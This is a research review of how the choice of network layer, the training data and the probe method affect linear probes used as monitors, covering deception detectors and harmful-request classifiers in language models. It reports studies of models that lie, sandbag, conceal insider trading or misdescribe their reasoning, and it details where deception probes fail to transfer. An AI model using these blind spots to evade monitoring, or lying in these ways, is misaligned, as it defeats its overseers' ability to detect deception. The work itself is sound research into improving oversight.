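A probe can fail at the last layer because the network has discarded the relevant information, or because the probe's training data led it to use the wrong part of the information that remains. The "few-shot" version of the experiment helps separate these explanations because its probes trained on labelled examples from the shifted distribution.

On Waterbirds, this almost removed the gap. Worst-group accuracy was 94.0% at layer 7 and 93.9% at layer 8, so the last layer still contained what a linear probe needed to recognise the birds. The original probe had failed because the background in its training images predicted the label nearly as well as the bird did. On CelebA, the gap shrank from 26 points to about 1. Probes trained with the right labels could likewise still recover the truth from the final layers of the quirky models.

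The gap between the best intermediate layer and the last layer did not close on coloured digits. The task in this dataset is to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Some of the training labels are wrong, and colour predicts them better than the digit does, but colour is no longer useful in the test images. The best intermediate layer was 7 points ahead of the last layer when the probes were trained on the original data, and 16.8 points ahead in a ResNet whose probes were trained on plentiful shifted data. The last layer of this ResNet had apparently lost information about the digit's shape, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to read.

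The same comparison in a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, gave an advantage of only 1.1 points on coloured digits and a disadvantage of 0.2 points on damaged CIFAR-100 images. Current language models are also transformers, so the differences in the ResNets may be larger than a monitor's builder should expect.

The choice of layer mattered more when shifted examples were scarce. With at most 3% of the available examples used for training, the best intermediate layer was 5.7 points better than the last on Waterbirds and 27.0 points better on MultiCelebA. These gains may not carry over to an operator who has confirmed only a few real cases of deception and wants to retrain a probe on them. The researchers used the remaining examples to choose the layer, and the operator would not have that many left over.

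### A measure of how far the test images move

Uselis and Oh suspected that intermediate layers transfer better because their activations change less under a shift. They defined a sensitivity score for each layer and each group of images:

sensitivity = |1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|

D(train, test) is the average squared distance between the activations of a training image and a test image, and D(train, train) is the same average for pairs of training images. If D(train, test) is 14 and D(train, train) is 10, the sensitivity is 0.4. If the two averages are equal, the sensitivity is zero.

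In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the rare groups had much higher sensitivity at the last layer than at intermediate ones, which fits the idea that earlier layers are more stable. A high score means that the network represents new images from a group, such as blond men, differently from the training images of that same group. The score does not compare common images with rare ones. The most likely reason for a high score is that the network memorised the few training examples, as Uselis and Oh suggest elsewhere in the paper.

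If so, some of the last layer's failure is specific to this experiment. The probes were trained on the same images as the network, and a network's activations for memorised images are a poor guide to its activations for new ones. People who build deception probes normally use examples written after the language model was trained, or at least not labelled for deception during its training. These probes could still learn shortcuts, but this kind of memorisation would be less likely to affect them.

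### Distance from the pretraining data

Other experiments began with general-purpose vision models rather than networks trained on the probe's own task. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a pretrained vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets, both before and after fine-tuning it on each dataset. After fine-tuning, probes worked best on the last layer. Without fine-tuning, probes on the last layers did worse as the images became less like the pretraining data.

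In 2025, Oscar Skean and colleagues attributed the advantage of middle layers to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of its input. Their vision experiments used only ImageNet, which was part of the pretraining data of the models they tested. The vision transformer in the new study was not autoregressive, but its middle layers were still better on unfamiliar images.

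*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) later extended the work to 15 vision models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and 18 datasets. It compared the best probe from any layer, and any position within a layer, with the standard probe on the last layer's output. The best probe's gain over the standard one tended to be larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between gain and difficulty.

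Part of this correlation arises because the researchers defined difficulty as the standard probe's average error rate, which also limits how much a better probe can gain. When the standard probe is already 99.7% accurate, as one model's was on a set of flower photographs, no other probe can beat it by more than 0.3 percentage points. The reported gains are also upper limits, because the search used test accuracy.

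A second experiment avoids some of these problems and is closer to what happens to a monitor. The researchers trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then applied them unchanged to increasingly damaged images. As the damage increased, the gain from using the best location grew, and that location moved towards earlier layers. A limit on the possible gain would not explain this movement. No single depth was best for all inputs, so a layer chosen for mild damage could be too late for severe damage.

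The gains were smaller in models with more pretraining. On average, the best location reduced the error rate by 15.7% in the family with the least pretraining and by 7.6% in the family with the most. These families also differ in architecture and training method, so pretraining may not be the only cause. Still, the trend is consistent with Harun and colleagues' finding that more diverse training data weaken the tunnel.

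### Where in a layer to probe

Each transformer layer has an attention module, which combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the vector at each position. The standard feed-forward network expands the vector to about four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and compresses it back to its original length. Most probes read the residual stream after all these steps, but they could read any of the intermediate results.

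In the 15 vision models, the expanded vector inside the feed-forward network was the best module to probe for 65% of the combinations of model and dataset. Probing this vector at the last layer captured 42% of the maximum gain, while searching all layers of the residual stream captured 32%, so choosing a different module helped somewhat more than choosing a different layer. The best probe was most often at the last layer, so the results do not support avoiding that layer in every vision model.

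The module that gives the best accuracy on ordinary images can also do worse than another on shifted ones. In the earlier study of one vision transformer, the residual stream gave higher accuracy than the expanded vector on ordinary CIFAR-10 (92.1% against 85.3%) but lower accuracy on motion-blurred images (67.8% against 71.2%). Under a strong shift, the expanded vector's accuracy dropped sharply in the final layers. That study read a single summary token instead of averaging over the image, which may be why its last-layer results were less favourable.

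### What carries over to language models

The larger study also covered nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks. The best depth was between 50% and 70%, and the best location improved average accuracy by 2.0 to 4.1 points over the residual stream at the last layer. Most of that gain depended on the choice of module. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth within the residual stream improved accuracy by only about half a point on average, and one model got worse.

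These probes were trained and tested on the same tasks, so the experiment did not measure transfer. But it showed that the last layer of a language model usually lacks the advantage in held-out accuracy that it has in an image classifier. A builder who chooses a layer by held-out accuracy is therefore unlikely to choose the last one. The realistic risk is choosing a fairly late layer over a middle one because it scores slightly higher.

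Strong neural collapse also seems less likely in a language model, which learns from extremely varied text and chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens. The tunnel was strongest in networks trained on data with little variety. Harmful requests might be a partial exception, because developers train chat models to refuse them. That training can push later layers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, somewhat as fine-tuning did in the vision transformer. None of the image studies tested this.

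Safety probes do share the problem of ambiguous labels with image classifiers. The bird and its background usually go together in Waterbirds, just as the truth and the model's answer go together in Alice's prompts, and deception and the instruction to deceive go together in Bajwa and Poesio's training data. Worst-group accuracy is a useful check in all three cases. For a deception monitor, a builder could test separately on lies told with an instruction to lie, lies told without one, and honest answers given despite one, then compare layers by their lowest accuracy on any group. This requires labelled examples of each group and can only detect shortcuts the builder has already thought of.

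## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lying they were not trained on

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes to detect deception from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They used two sets of staged examples. One pairs simple statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, a design that Bajwa and Poesio later adopted. The other contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes on more realistic deception by the same model, such as deliberately underperforming on an evaluation (sandbagging) and concealing insider trading. Several later studies reused the probes' design and test data.

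The probes transferred well, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on the evaluation datasets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the team's probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. But those chats were unrelated to deception, and honest answers in a situation that tempts the model to lie may be harder to distinguish from lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves considered its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

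Apollo's probes read the activations at layer 22 of 80 (27.5% depth). According to Bajwa and Poesio, Apollo chose this layer by comparing trained logistic regression probes. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their high-stakes probes. Bajwa and Poesio say that this choice used only training data, but they don't say the same about Apollo's. Good results at layer 22 don't show whether a layer with a higher or lower held-out score would have transferred better.

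### Held-out scores too close to rank the layers

On Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe came within 0.004 of a perfect AUROC on held-out data at every layer from 11 to 20. Differences that small don't show which of these layers will work best on other kinds of lies. The researchers tested transfer only at layer 12, so a later layer might have done better or worse.

The two transfer tests gave very different results. In the first, called AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions of an example contain the same answer. An AI salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the opening instruction determines whether this is true. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992. The second test used the role-plays mentioned earlier, in which the honest and deceptive answers are worded differently. The best AUROC was 0.706, and at a 1% false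 positive rate that probe caught less than 8% of the lies.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar was easier because, as in the training data, the answers are identical and only the instruction changes. *Rift* (2026) is an extreme example of a shared format. It trained a logistic regression probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about another, such as science, with the same prompt template throughout. All six combinations of subjects gave an AUROC of 1.000 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and repeating the geography-to-science test at every layer never gave one below 0.965. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Changing only the subject is therefore a weak test of transfer, and it's no better than held-out data for ranking layers.

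When scores are this close to the maximum, the top-scoring layer can be almost anywhere. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data for four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to an online summary of the paper, the best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62. Models from the same family, trained to do the same things, probably do not represent deception at 31% depth in one size and 97% in the next. More likely, several layers were nearly tied and small differences determined which scored highest. A builder who chose the top-scoring layer in the second model would have put the probe on almost the last layer.

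Bajwa and Poesio found less saturated scores for the other two behaviours they studied:

| Behaviour | Layer chosen (of 32) | Cross-validated AUROC | Transfer test | Best AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | role-plays | 0.706 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | false claims about arithmetic | 0.879 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | real conversations | 0.774 |

The researchers think the chosen layer moves later as the behaviour becomes more complex. The deception probe has to distinguish two personas given in the instruction, the sycophancy probe has to combine the reply with the truth of the user's claim, and the high-stakes probe has to assess a whole situation. Three behaviours are too few to establish this, and each had its own dataset, which could also explain the pattern. The researchers also chose every layer using a difference-in-means probe that averaged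 over tokens. The best sycophancy probe used only the last token, so layer 19 may not have been the best layer for it.

Whatever its cause, the pattern means that a builder cannot safely assume that a layer that works for one behaviour will work for another, even within one model. Reusing a choice of layer in a different model is no safer. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same role-plays where Bajwa and Poesio's probes reached only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that Apollo's larger model represents deception more clearly, but the two studies also differ in the wording of the instructions and in relative depth, so model size may not be the only reason.

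### Four kinds of lie at two depths

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, made it easier to compare depths on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced, divided into seven datasets. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This excludes false statements made out of ignorance.

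Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the datasets using Mistral-Small-3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a different collection, DolusChat, and began with outright fabrications because those contradict the facts most directly. They compared two depths, 20% and 66%. These are the AUROCs of the logistic regression probe:

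| Dataset | What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | itself, for example whether it is human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | the answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 |

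The later layer was better on the first two kinds of lie and much worse on the third. Both layers were almost equally bad on the fourth. These differences mostly cancel out in the average over the four datasets, which only falls from 0.485 to 0.46.

Several of the scores are below 0.5, so a monitor that flags the answers with the highest probe outputs would tend to flag honest answers first. A probe with such a score responds to something that distinguishes lies from honest answers in this dataset, but with the opposite sign from the training data. A probe that found no signal would score near 0.5.

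Reversing the probe's sign would turn 0.31 into 0.69 and 0.13 into 0.87, but it would also turn the 0.84 on Convincing Game into 0.16. An operator would need labelled examples of each new kind of lie to know when to reverse the probe, and could use those examples to train a better probe instead.

Moustafa and colleagues also estimated how well a probe could do with the right labels. They asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", supplied the answer "No", and recorded the activations at the end of that exchange. They trained a probe on these activations for half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. On Harm-Pressure Choice, this probe's score rose from 0.75 at the earlier layer to 0.82 at the later one, while the score of the probe trained on DolusChat fell from 0.64 to 0.31. The comparison is rough because the two probes read different tokens, but it suggests that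 these lies were easier to detect at the later layer with a probe trained on them, and harder with one trained on other lies.

Like logistic regression, four other kinds of probe trained on the same data did worse on Harm-Pressure Choice at the later layer. One of them, difference in means, fell from 0.62 to 0.31. On Convincing Game, logistic regression improved at the later layer, but difference in means fell from 0.62 to 0.44. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies told under harm pressure are mixed up with the model's tendency to refuse, and that later layers may blur the surface features that a linear probe could use to recognise them. They did not test this explanation.

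The choice of depths was fair. The first was the default in Liars' Bench, and the second came from an earlier study in which deception was easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers. But two depths are not enough to locate a peak, and this study gives no significance tests. The results are still good evidence that the better depth depends on the kind of lie. However, the study doesn't report the probes' accuracy on held-out DolusChat examples at each depth, so it's unclear whether a builder who chose a depth by held-out accuracy, as is usual, would have kept the worse one.

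### The same recipe at layer 20 and layer 40

The same problem appeared with Llama-3.3-70B on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, where the standard Liars' Bench probe had an AUROC of 0.12. Like Apollo's probe, it is trained on honest and deceptive instructions. It reads layer 20 of 80. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes the same way at two layers. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, the middle of the network, which they had chosen in advance as their main depth.

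A builder might conclude that the probe had simply been too early in the network. The words of the replies offer a less impressive explanation. Of the 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, such as "I do not know the answer." Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are denials. A detector that ignored activations and merely checked whether the reply was a denial would therefore have an AUROC of

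0.5 + (125/139 − 135/2,000) / 2 ≈ 0.916

At layer 40, about one in forty random directions reaches at least 0.926. Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40 may therefore have mainly changed how it scores a denial, and that alone could account for most of the jump.

To separate knowledge from wording, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest denials. The layer-40 probe scored 0.779, somewhat above the 0.733 that one in forty random directions reached. This is evidence of a signal beyond wording, but the lies and honest denials answered different questions, and the probe may have responded to those differences. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe with an AUROC of 0.936 flagged none of the 139 lies.

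Depth also affected results on the other datasets. Across the five built from Llama's own responses, the average AUROC was 0.682 for the benchmark's probe at layer 20 and 0.778 for the new one at layer 40. The average rose only because the new probe did much better on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report. Without that dataset, these figures imply that the average fell from about 0.82 to about 0.74. In the insider-trading dataset, for instance, the layer-40 probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Layer 40 is therefore the better choice for detecting lies told under harm pressure, but not, on average, for the other four kinds.

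The paper's main proposal is a direction in a model's activations that can be found without labelled lies. The researchers had each model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activation of the honest roles from that of the deceptive ones. In Llama, this direction worked almost equally well at layers 20 and 40, with average transfer AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.916. In Qwen2.5-72B, it stayed near chance through the first 71% of the network, scoring 0.453 at the middle layer the researchers had chosen in advance, then reached 0.852 at one later layer. They found that later layer only by looking at the test results, which a builder without labelled lies of the right kind could not do.

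### A useful direction that the probe did not learn

The few-shot image experiments tested whether a layer lacked information or the probe failed to use it properly. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked the same question about deception at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on Apollo's role-plays and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and a sandbagging dataset.

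They also found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most, their top principal components. They then trained another probe on each target dataset, allowing it to use only these 100 directions and testing it on examples it had not seen. The AUROCs were:

| Target dataset | Probe trained on role-plays | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
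| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information was therefore available at layer 15, even within a small part of the variation in the role-plays, but the first probe had put its weight on the wrong directions. Natarajan and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-9B. In nine cases out of ten, probes trained on part of a test dataset scored almost perfectly on the rest, at the same layer where a probe trained on instructions did much worse.

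Yoo and Skapars next tried to improve the role-play probe without moving it to another layer. They added principal components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved performance on the target, but still fitted the probe's weights to the role-plays. With 8 to 15 components, on average, the probe came close to one trained on the target itself. Its AUROC was 0.929 for the insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. These scores are upper limits because the search used labelled target examples.

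Two obvious ways of ranking the components failed to recover this improvement. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same transfer as before, so the directions most useful for held-out accuracy were not the ones that generalised. Choosing the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the target dataset, then refitting their weights on role-plays, gave worse-than-chance results for sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive examples in both datasets but need a different weight, or even the opposite sign, in each.

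A method that used no target data did better. A language model read the role-play examples at the two ends of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely that contrast was to apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. The sandbagging score is still poor. All these results come from one model and one training set.

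Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because it had the best AUROC across domains in an earlier study of truthfulness probes. That is a better reason to choose a layer than its held-out accuracy, yet the role-play probe still scored only 0.606 on sandbagging. A different layer might have done better, since they tried no others, but the experiment shows that large gains are possible without changing the layer.

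### How much depends on the layer

To compare the layer's effect with that of other choices, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts in the training examples, the tokens that the probe reads, and the layer. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the spread in the probes' scores into shares associated with each choice. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%.

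The wording of the instructions used to train a probe could make a big difference. On one test, in which models lie about well-known facts under pressure, the probe trained with the default wording had an AUROC of 0.374, meaning it tended to rank lies below honest answers. Another probe at the same layer, trained with an instruction to give the more convenient answer even when it is inaccurate, reached 0.697. However, the researchers identified this wording as the best by looking at the test results. When they instead used a small validation set to choose one wording for all ten tests, the average AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

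A factor's share of variance also depends on how widely the researchers vary it. On Gemma, they compared dozens of instruction pairs but only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which lie between about half and three quarters of the way through the network. They tested no layer near the 20% depth in Moustafa and colleagues' study. The 2.7% is some reassurance for a builder choosing among layers in the second half, but it does not apply to a choice between an early layer and a late one.

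The kinds of lie in the validation set also matter. Natarajan and colleagues drew theirs from AI Liar, Convincing Game and a dataset in which the model lies on instruction. It contained no lies told under harm pressure, where the other studies found that depth had the largest effects. Mixing kinds of lie can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. In Moustafa and colleagues' results, depth would seem to make almost no difference on average, although the AUROC for one dataset fell by 0.33.

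Kumar tested whether a probe might fail on a new kind of lie because the model represents that kind at a different layer, in which case moving the probe should help. According to the online summary of the paper, Kumar retrained the probe on the original data at the layer that was best for the new kind of lie. Performance fell slightly, by 0.048 in the model with 12 billion parameters and by 0.028 in the one with 27 billion. Kumar concluded that the failure was geometric, meaning that different kinds of deception lie along different directions, and was not caused by a mismatch of layers.

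This is good evidence against that explanation, but the choice of layer could still matter. The test moved the probe to the layer where a probe trained on the new lies could best separate them, which may not be the layer where a probe trained on other lies transfers best. On Harm-Pressure Choice, the later layer was better for a probe trained on those lies but far worse for transfer. To rule out an effect of depth, a study would have to test transfer at every layer and find about the same result at each.

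Changing the training data often improves a probe more than changing its layer. Kumar's probes collapsed on text in an unfamiliar style, such as slang or pirate speech, but recovered to an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles once the training set included several others. Al Zami and colleagues tested both kinds of change on Llama. Moving a probe trained on instruction pairs from layer 20 to layer 40 raised its average across five datasets by 0.096, but the gain came entirely from one dataset. Keeping the probe at layer 40 and training it instead on lies and honest answers that Llama had written itself raised the average by a further 0.100. Better training data are therefore the more dependable improvement, while changing the layer can greatly improve detection of one kind of lie and worsen detection of another.

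### Detectors with no layer to choose

If probes failed to transfer mainly because they were placed at the wrong layer, a detector that could use the whole network should transfer much better. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested such detectors by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie.

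The researchers collected lies from models in eight families, across 12 settings. In some settings, the models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. In others, they hid an ability, agreed with a user's mistake or gave a false explanation of their own reasoning. The researchers trained the detectors on half of the categories and tested them on both halves. On the kinds of lie included in training, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, the AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

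Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, and this surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lying did. One detector trained to recognise false claims of inability in a task with text characters also worked on chess positions where the model pretended to be bad at chess. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-plays. The detectors had therefore probably learned features of each setting, much as a probe can learn to detect an instruction or a denial.

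The labels may explain part of the failure. GPT-5, judging with access to the relevant facts, changed about a quarter of the original labels, and the researchers still had trouble trusting the result. Some responses they counted as lies may have been confusion, or a habit of agreeing with the user. A model that gives a false account of its reasoning may also lack access to the real cause of its answer, in which case it is not hiding anything a detector could find.

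Training on more kinds of lie did not improve transfer for Hopkins and colleagues, whereas more varied data greatly improved Kumar's probes. Kumar added new styles of speech to the same staged lies, so the probe could learn to ignore style and keep the rest of what it had learned. Hopkins and colleagues combined settings that differed in both the reason for lying and the form of the lie, so a detector could fit each setting separately without learning anything they had in common. Similarly, when Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the mixture was not the best training set for any of the four kinds of lie at either depth.

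## Detectors of harmful requests tested on unseen datasets

A harmful request is easier to label than a lie, because a reader can usually recognise it without knowing what the model believes. Researchers have published many collections of harmful requests, so a builder can train a probe on some collections and test it on others. Probes with almost perfect held-out scores do much worse in these tests. One study compared two probes, and the one with the higher held-out score did worse on unseen data.

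### What the probes had learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-layer activations from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined harmful requests from one collection with ordinary instructions from another. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on AdvBench and HarmBench, two unseen collections that contain only harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on requests from the BeaverTails collection caught 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. Another, trained on a different collection, caught 15% and 8%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, a classifier trained on this second collection caught less than 1% of either.

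These figures are recall at a fixed threshold, so they don't show how well the classifiers ranked requests. A classifier may have scored most harmful requests above most harmless ones even if nearly all the scores fell below the threshold. An operator who could not recalibrate the threshold would still miss the harmful requests below it, however well the classifier ranked them.

To help show what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier as a control, which only counts words and short phrases. Its held-out accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. High held-out accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

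GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions still flagged 79% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o phrased them differently, the classifier flagged only 4%. It had evidently learned the form of AdvBench's requests. The training data probably contained few harmless requests in that form, so relying on it would rarely have caused errors during training.

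The last control used harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of these.

When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and almost all of the ordinary instructions. As with the quirky models, the models had the knowledge, but the training examples had led the probe to rely on something else.

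### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A probe trained on a single harmful collection may be unusually narrow. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. They included harmful requests, attempts to get round a model's safety training, instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and harmless prompts. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains the probe on all datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each. Fomin compared the result with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing:

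| Model | Cross-validated AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. This would have been easy: a classifier that Fomin trained to name the dataset from last-layer activations was right 89% of the time. Single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap, though, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of labels.

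Fomin tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, but accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that help to detect malicious prompts, which would make it hard to remove the shortcut without harming detection. Fomin tested six other remedies, and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

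Even a leave-one-dataset-out test can be too easy if a similar dataset remains in the training set. Fomin's probe caught an average of 71% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when each was left out of training separately, but only 45% when both were left out together.

A larger test on Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) used 29 datasets to compare five probe designs, including some that Google's researchers had developed for Gemini. The simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation but averaged 0.814 on datasets left out of training, where the best of the five designs averaged 0.918. These averages cover the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

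Accuracy also varied much more between the left-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 or less between the folds of ordinary cross-validation. Part of this increase arises because accuracy means recall on an entirely malicious dataset and the share of prompts not flagged on an entirely harmless one. But some failures were extreme. On a dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, all five designs flagged more than 97% of the examples at the default threshold.

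Neither study shows that choosing a layer by held-out accuracy caused the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, both used the last layer by default. For the other three models, Fomin chose the layer with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so those results are probably slightly too favourable.

### A reversal between two kinds of probe

Sim and Park (2026) directly compare held-out and transfer rankings in *Geometry-Lite*. They tested probes for unsafe prompts on nine chat models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, using seven safety benchmarks. For the held-out scores, they trained on 70% of the prompts from all seven benchmarks and tested on the rest. For the transfer scores, they tested on each benchmark after training on the other six.

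One of their probes follows the usual workflow, using logistic regression at the layer that scored best on a validation part of the training data. Another uses all layers. At each layer ℓ, it takes the difference-in-means direction v_ℓ, scaled to length one, and measures how far the activation x_ℓ lies along it. A final logistic regression then combines the results from all L layers:

score = a₁(v₁·x₁) + a₂(v₂·x₂) + … + a_L(v_L·x_L) + b

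The weights a₁ to a_L determine how much each layer counts. A third probe combines the layers in the same way but uses a logistic regression score at each layer instead of the difference in means. These are the average AUROCs:

| Probe | Held-out data | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, difference in means | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 0.889 |

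The single-layer probe beat the difference-in-means probe on held-out data in all nine models. On unseen benchmarks, it did worse in 46 of the 63 model-benchmark combinations. Sim and Park chose the single layer using only the six training benchmarks, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Someone choosing between these two probes by held-out AUROC would have picked the one that transferred worse.

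The difference-in-means probe outperformed the single-layer probe by the most on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations (AUROC 0.877 versus 0.751), and on JBB-Behaviors (0.937 versus 0.832). BeaverTails was an exception, as the single-layer probe was better there in eight of the nine models.

This reversal is between kinds of probe. It is not evidence that early layers transfer better than late ones, because the single-layer probe could come from any layer and the other two read every layer. Sim and Park do not report how probes at different depths transferred.

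The two probes in the reversal also differ in the number of layers they use and in how they find a direction. The third row of the table suggests that the number of layers matters a great deal. With logistic regression, using all layers instead of one raised the average transfer score from 0.842 to 0.889, the same as difference in means.

To isolate the effect of the method, Sim and Park compared two probes that used every layer and combined the scores across layers in the same way. One scored a prompt by its distance from the average safe and unsafe activations, which is closely related to difference in means. The other used logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on held-out data (0.950 against 0.883) and slightly better on average across the unseen benchmarks (0.882 against 0.874). The ranking reversed only on three benchmarks that the researchers had labelled hard in advance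 (0.825 for logistic regression against 0.837 for distance from the averages). Changing only the method therefore produces a much smaller reversal.

The researchers also measured how far apart each method put safe and unsafe prompts:

separation = |m_safe − m_unsafe| / √(s²_safe + s²_unsafe)

Here m is the average score of a class and s² is the variance of its scores. When one of the three hard benchmarks was left out of training, logistic regression had an average separation of 2.80 on the training benchmarks but only 0.85 on the unseen one. For difference in means, the separation fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. Most of the separation that logistic regression achieved on the training prompts depended on those particular benchmarks.

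Sim and Park's own probe, which combines several kinds of score from every layer, had the highest average AUROC both on held-out data (0.955) and on unseen benchmarks (0.898), so a higher held-out score did not always go with worse transfer. None of the probes would have been a reliable monitor on the hard benchmarks. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe based on distance from the averages caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts, and its logistic regression counterpart caught 33.8%.

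### Accuracy at different depths

The effect of layer depth on held-out accuracy seems to depend on the model. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers at several layers on 14 categories of harm from BeaverTails. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, accuracy rose steadily with depth (rank correlation 0.93). In the larger Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.66, just short of statistical significance. The base version of the larger model, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, showed no clear trend (−0.21).

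Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning concentrates information about safety in later layers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They tested only one base model, and the confidence intervals for the two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model overlap widely. Within a model, the layers differed by only about 3 points.

Other studies found the best held-out results at earlier layers. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that the signal separating harmful from benign prompts was concentrated in a few intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen chat models. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which adds a classification suffix to each prompt, places its probes about two thirds of the way through the model because the two classes are easiest to separate there. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of three models, the middle layer did better than the last layer on held-out data in every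 case, but by at most 0.3 points.

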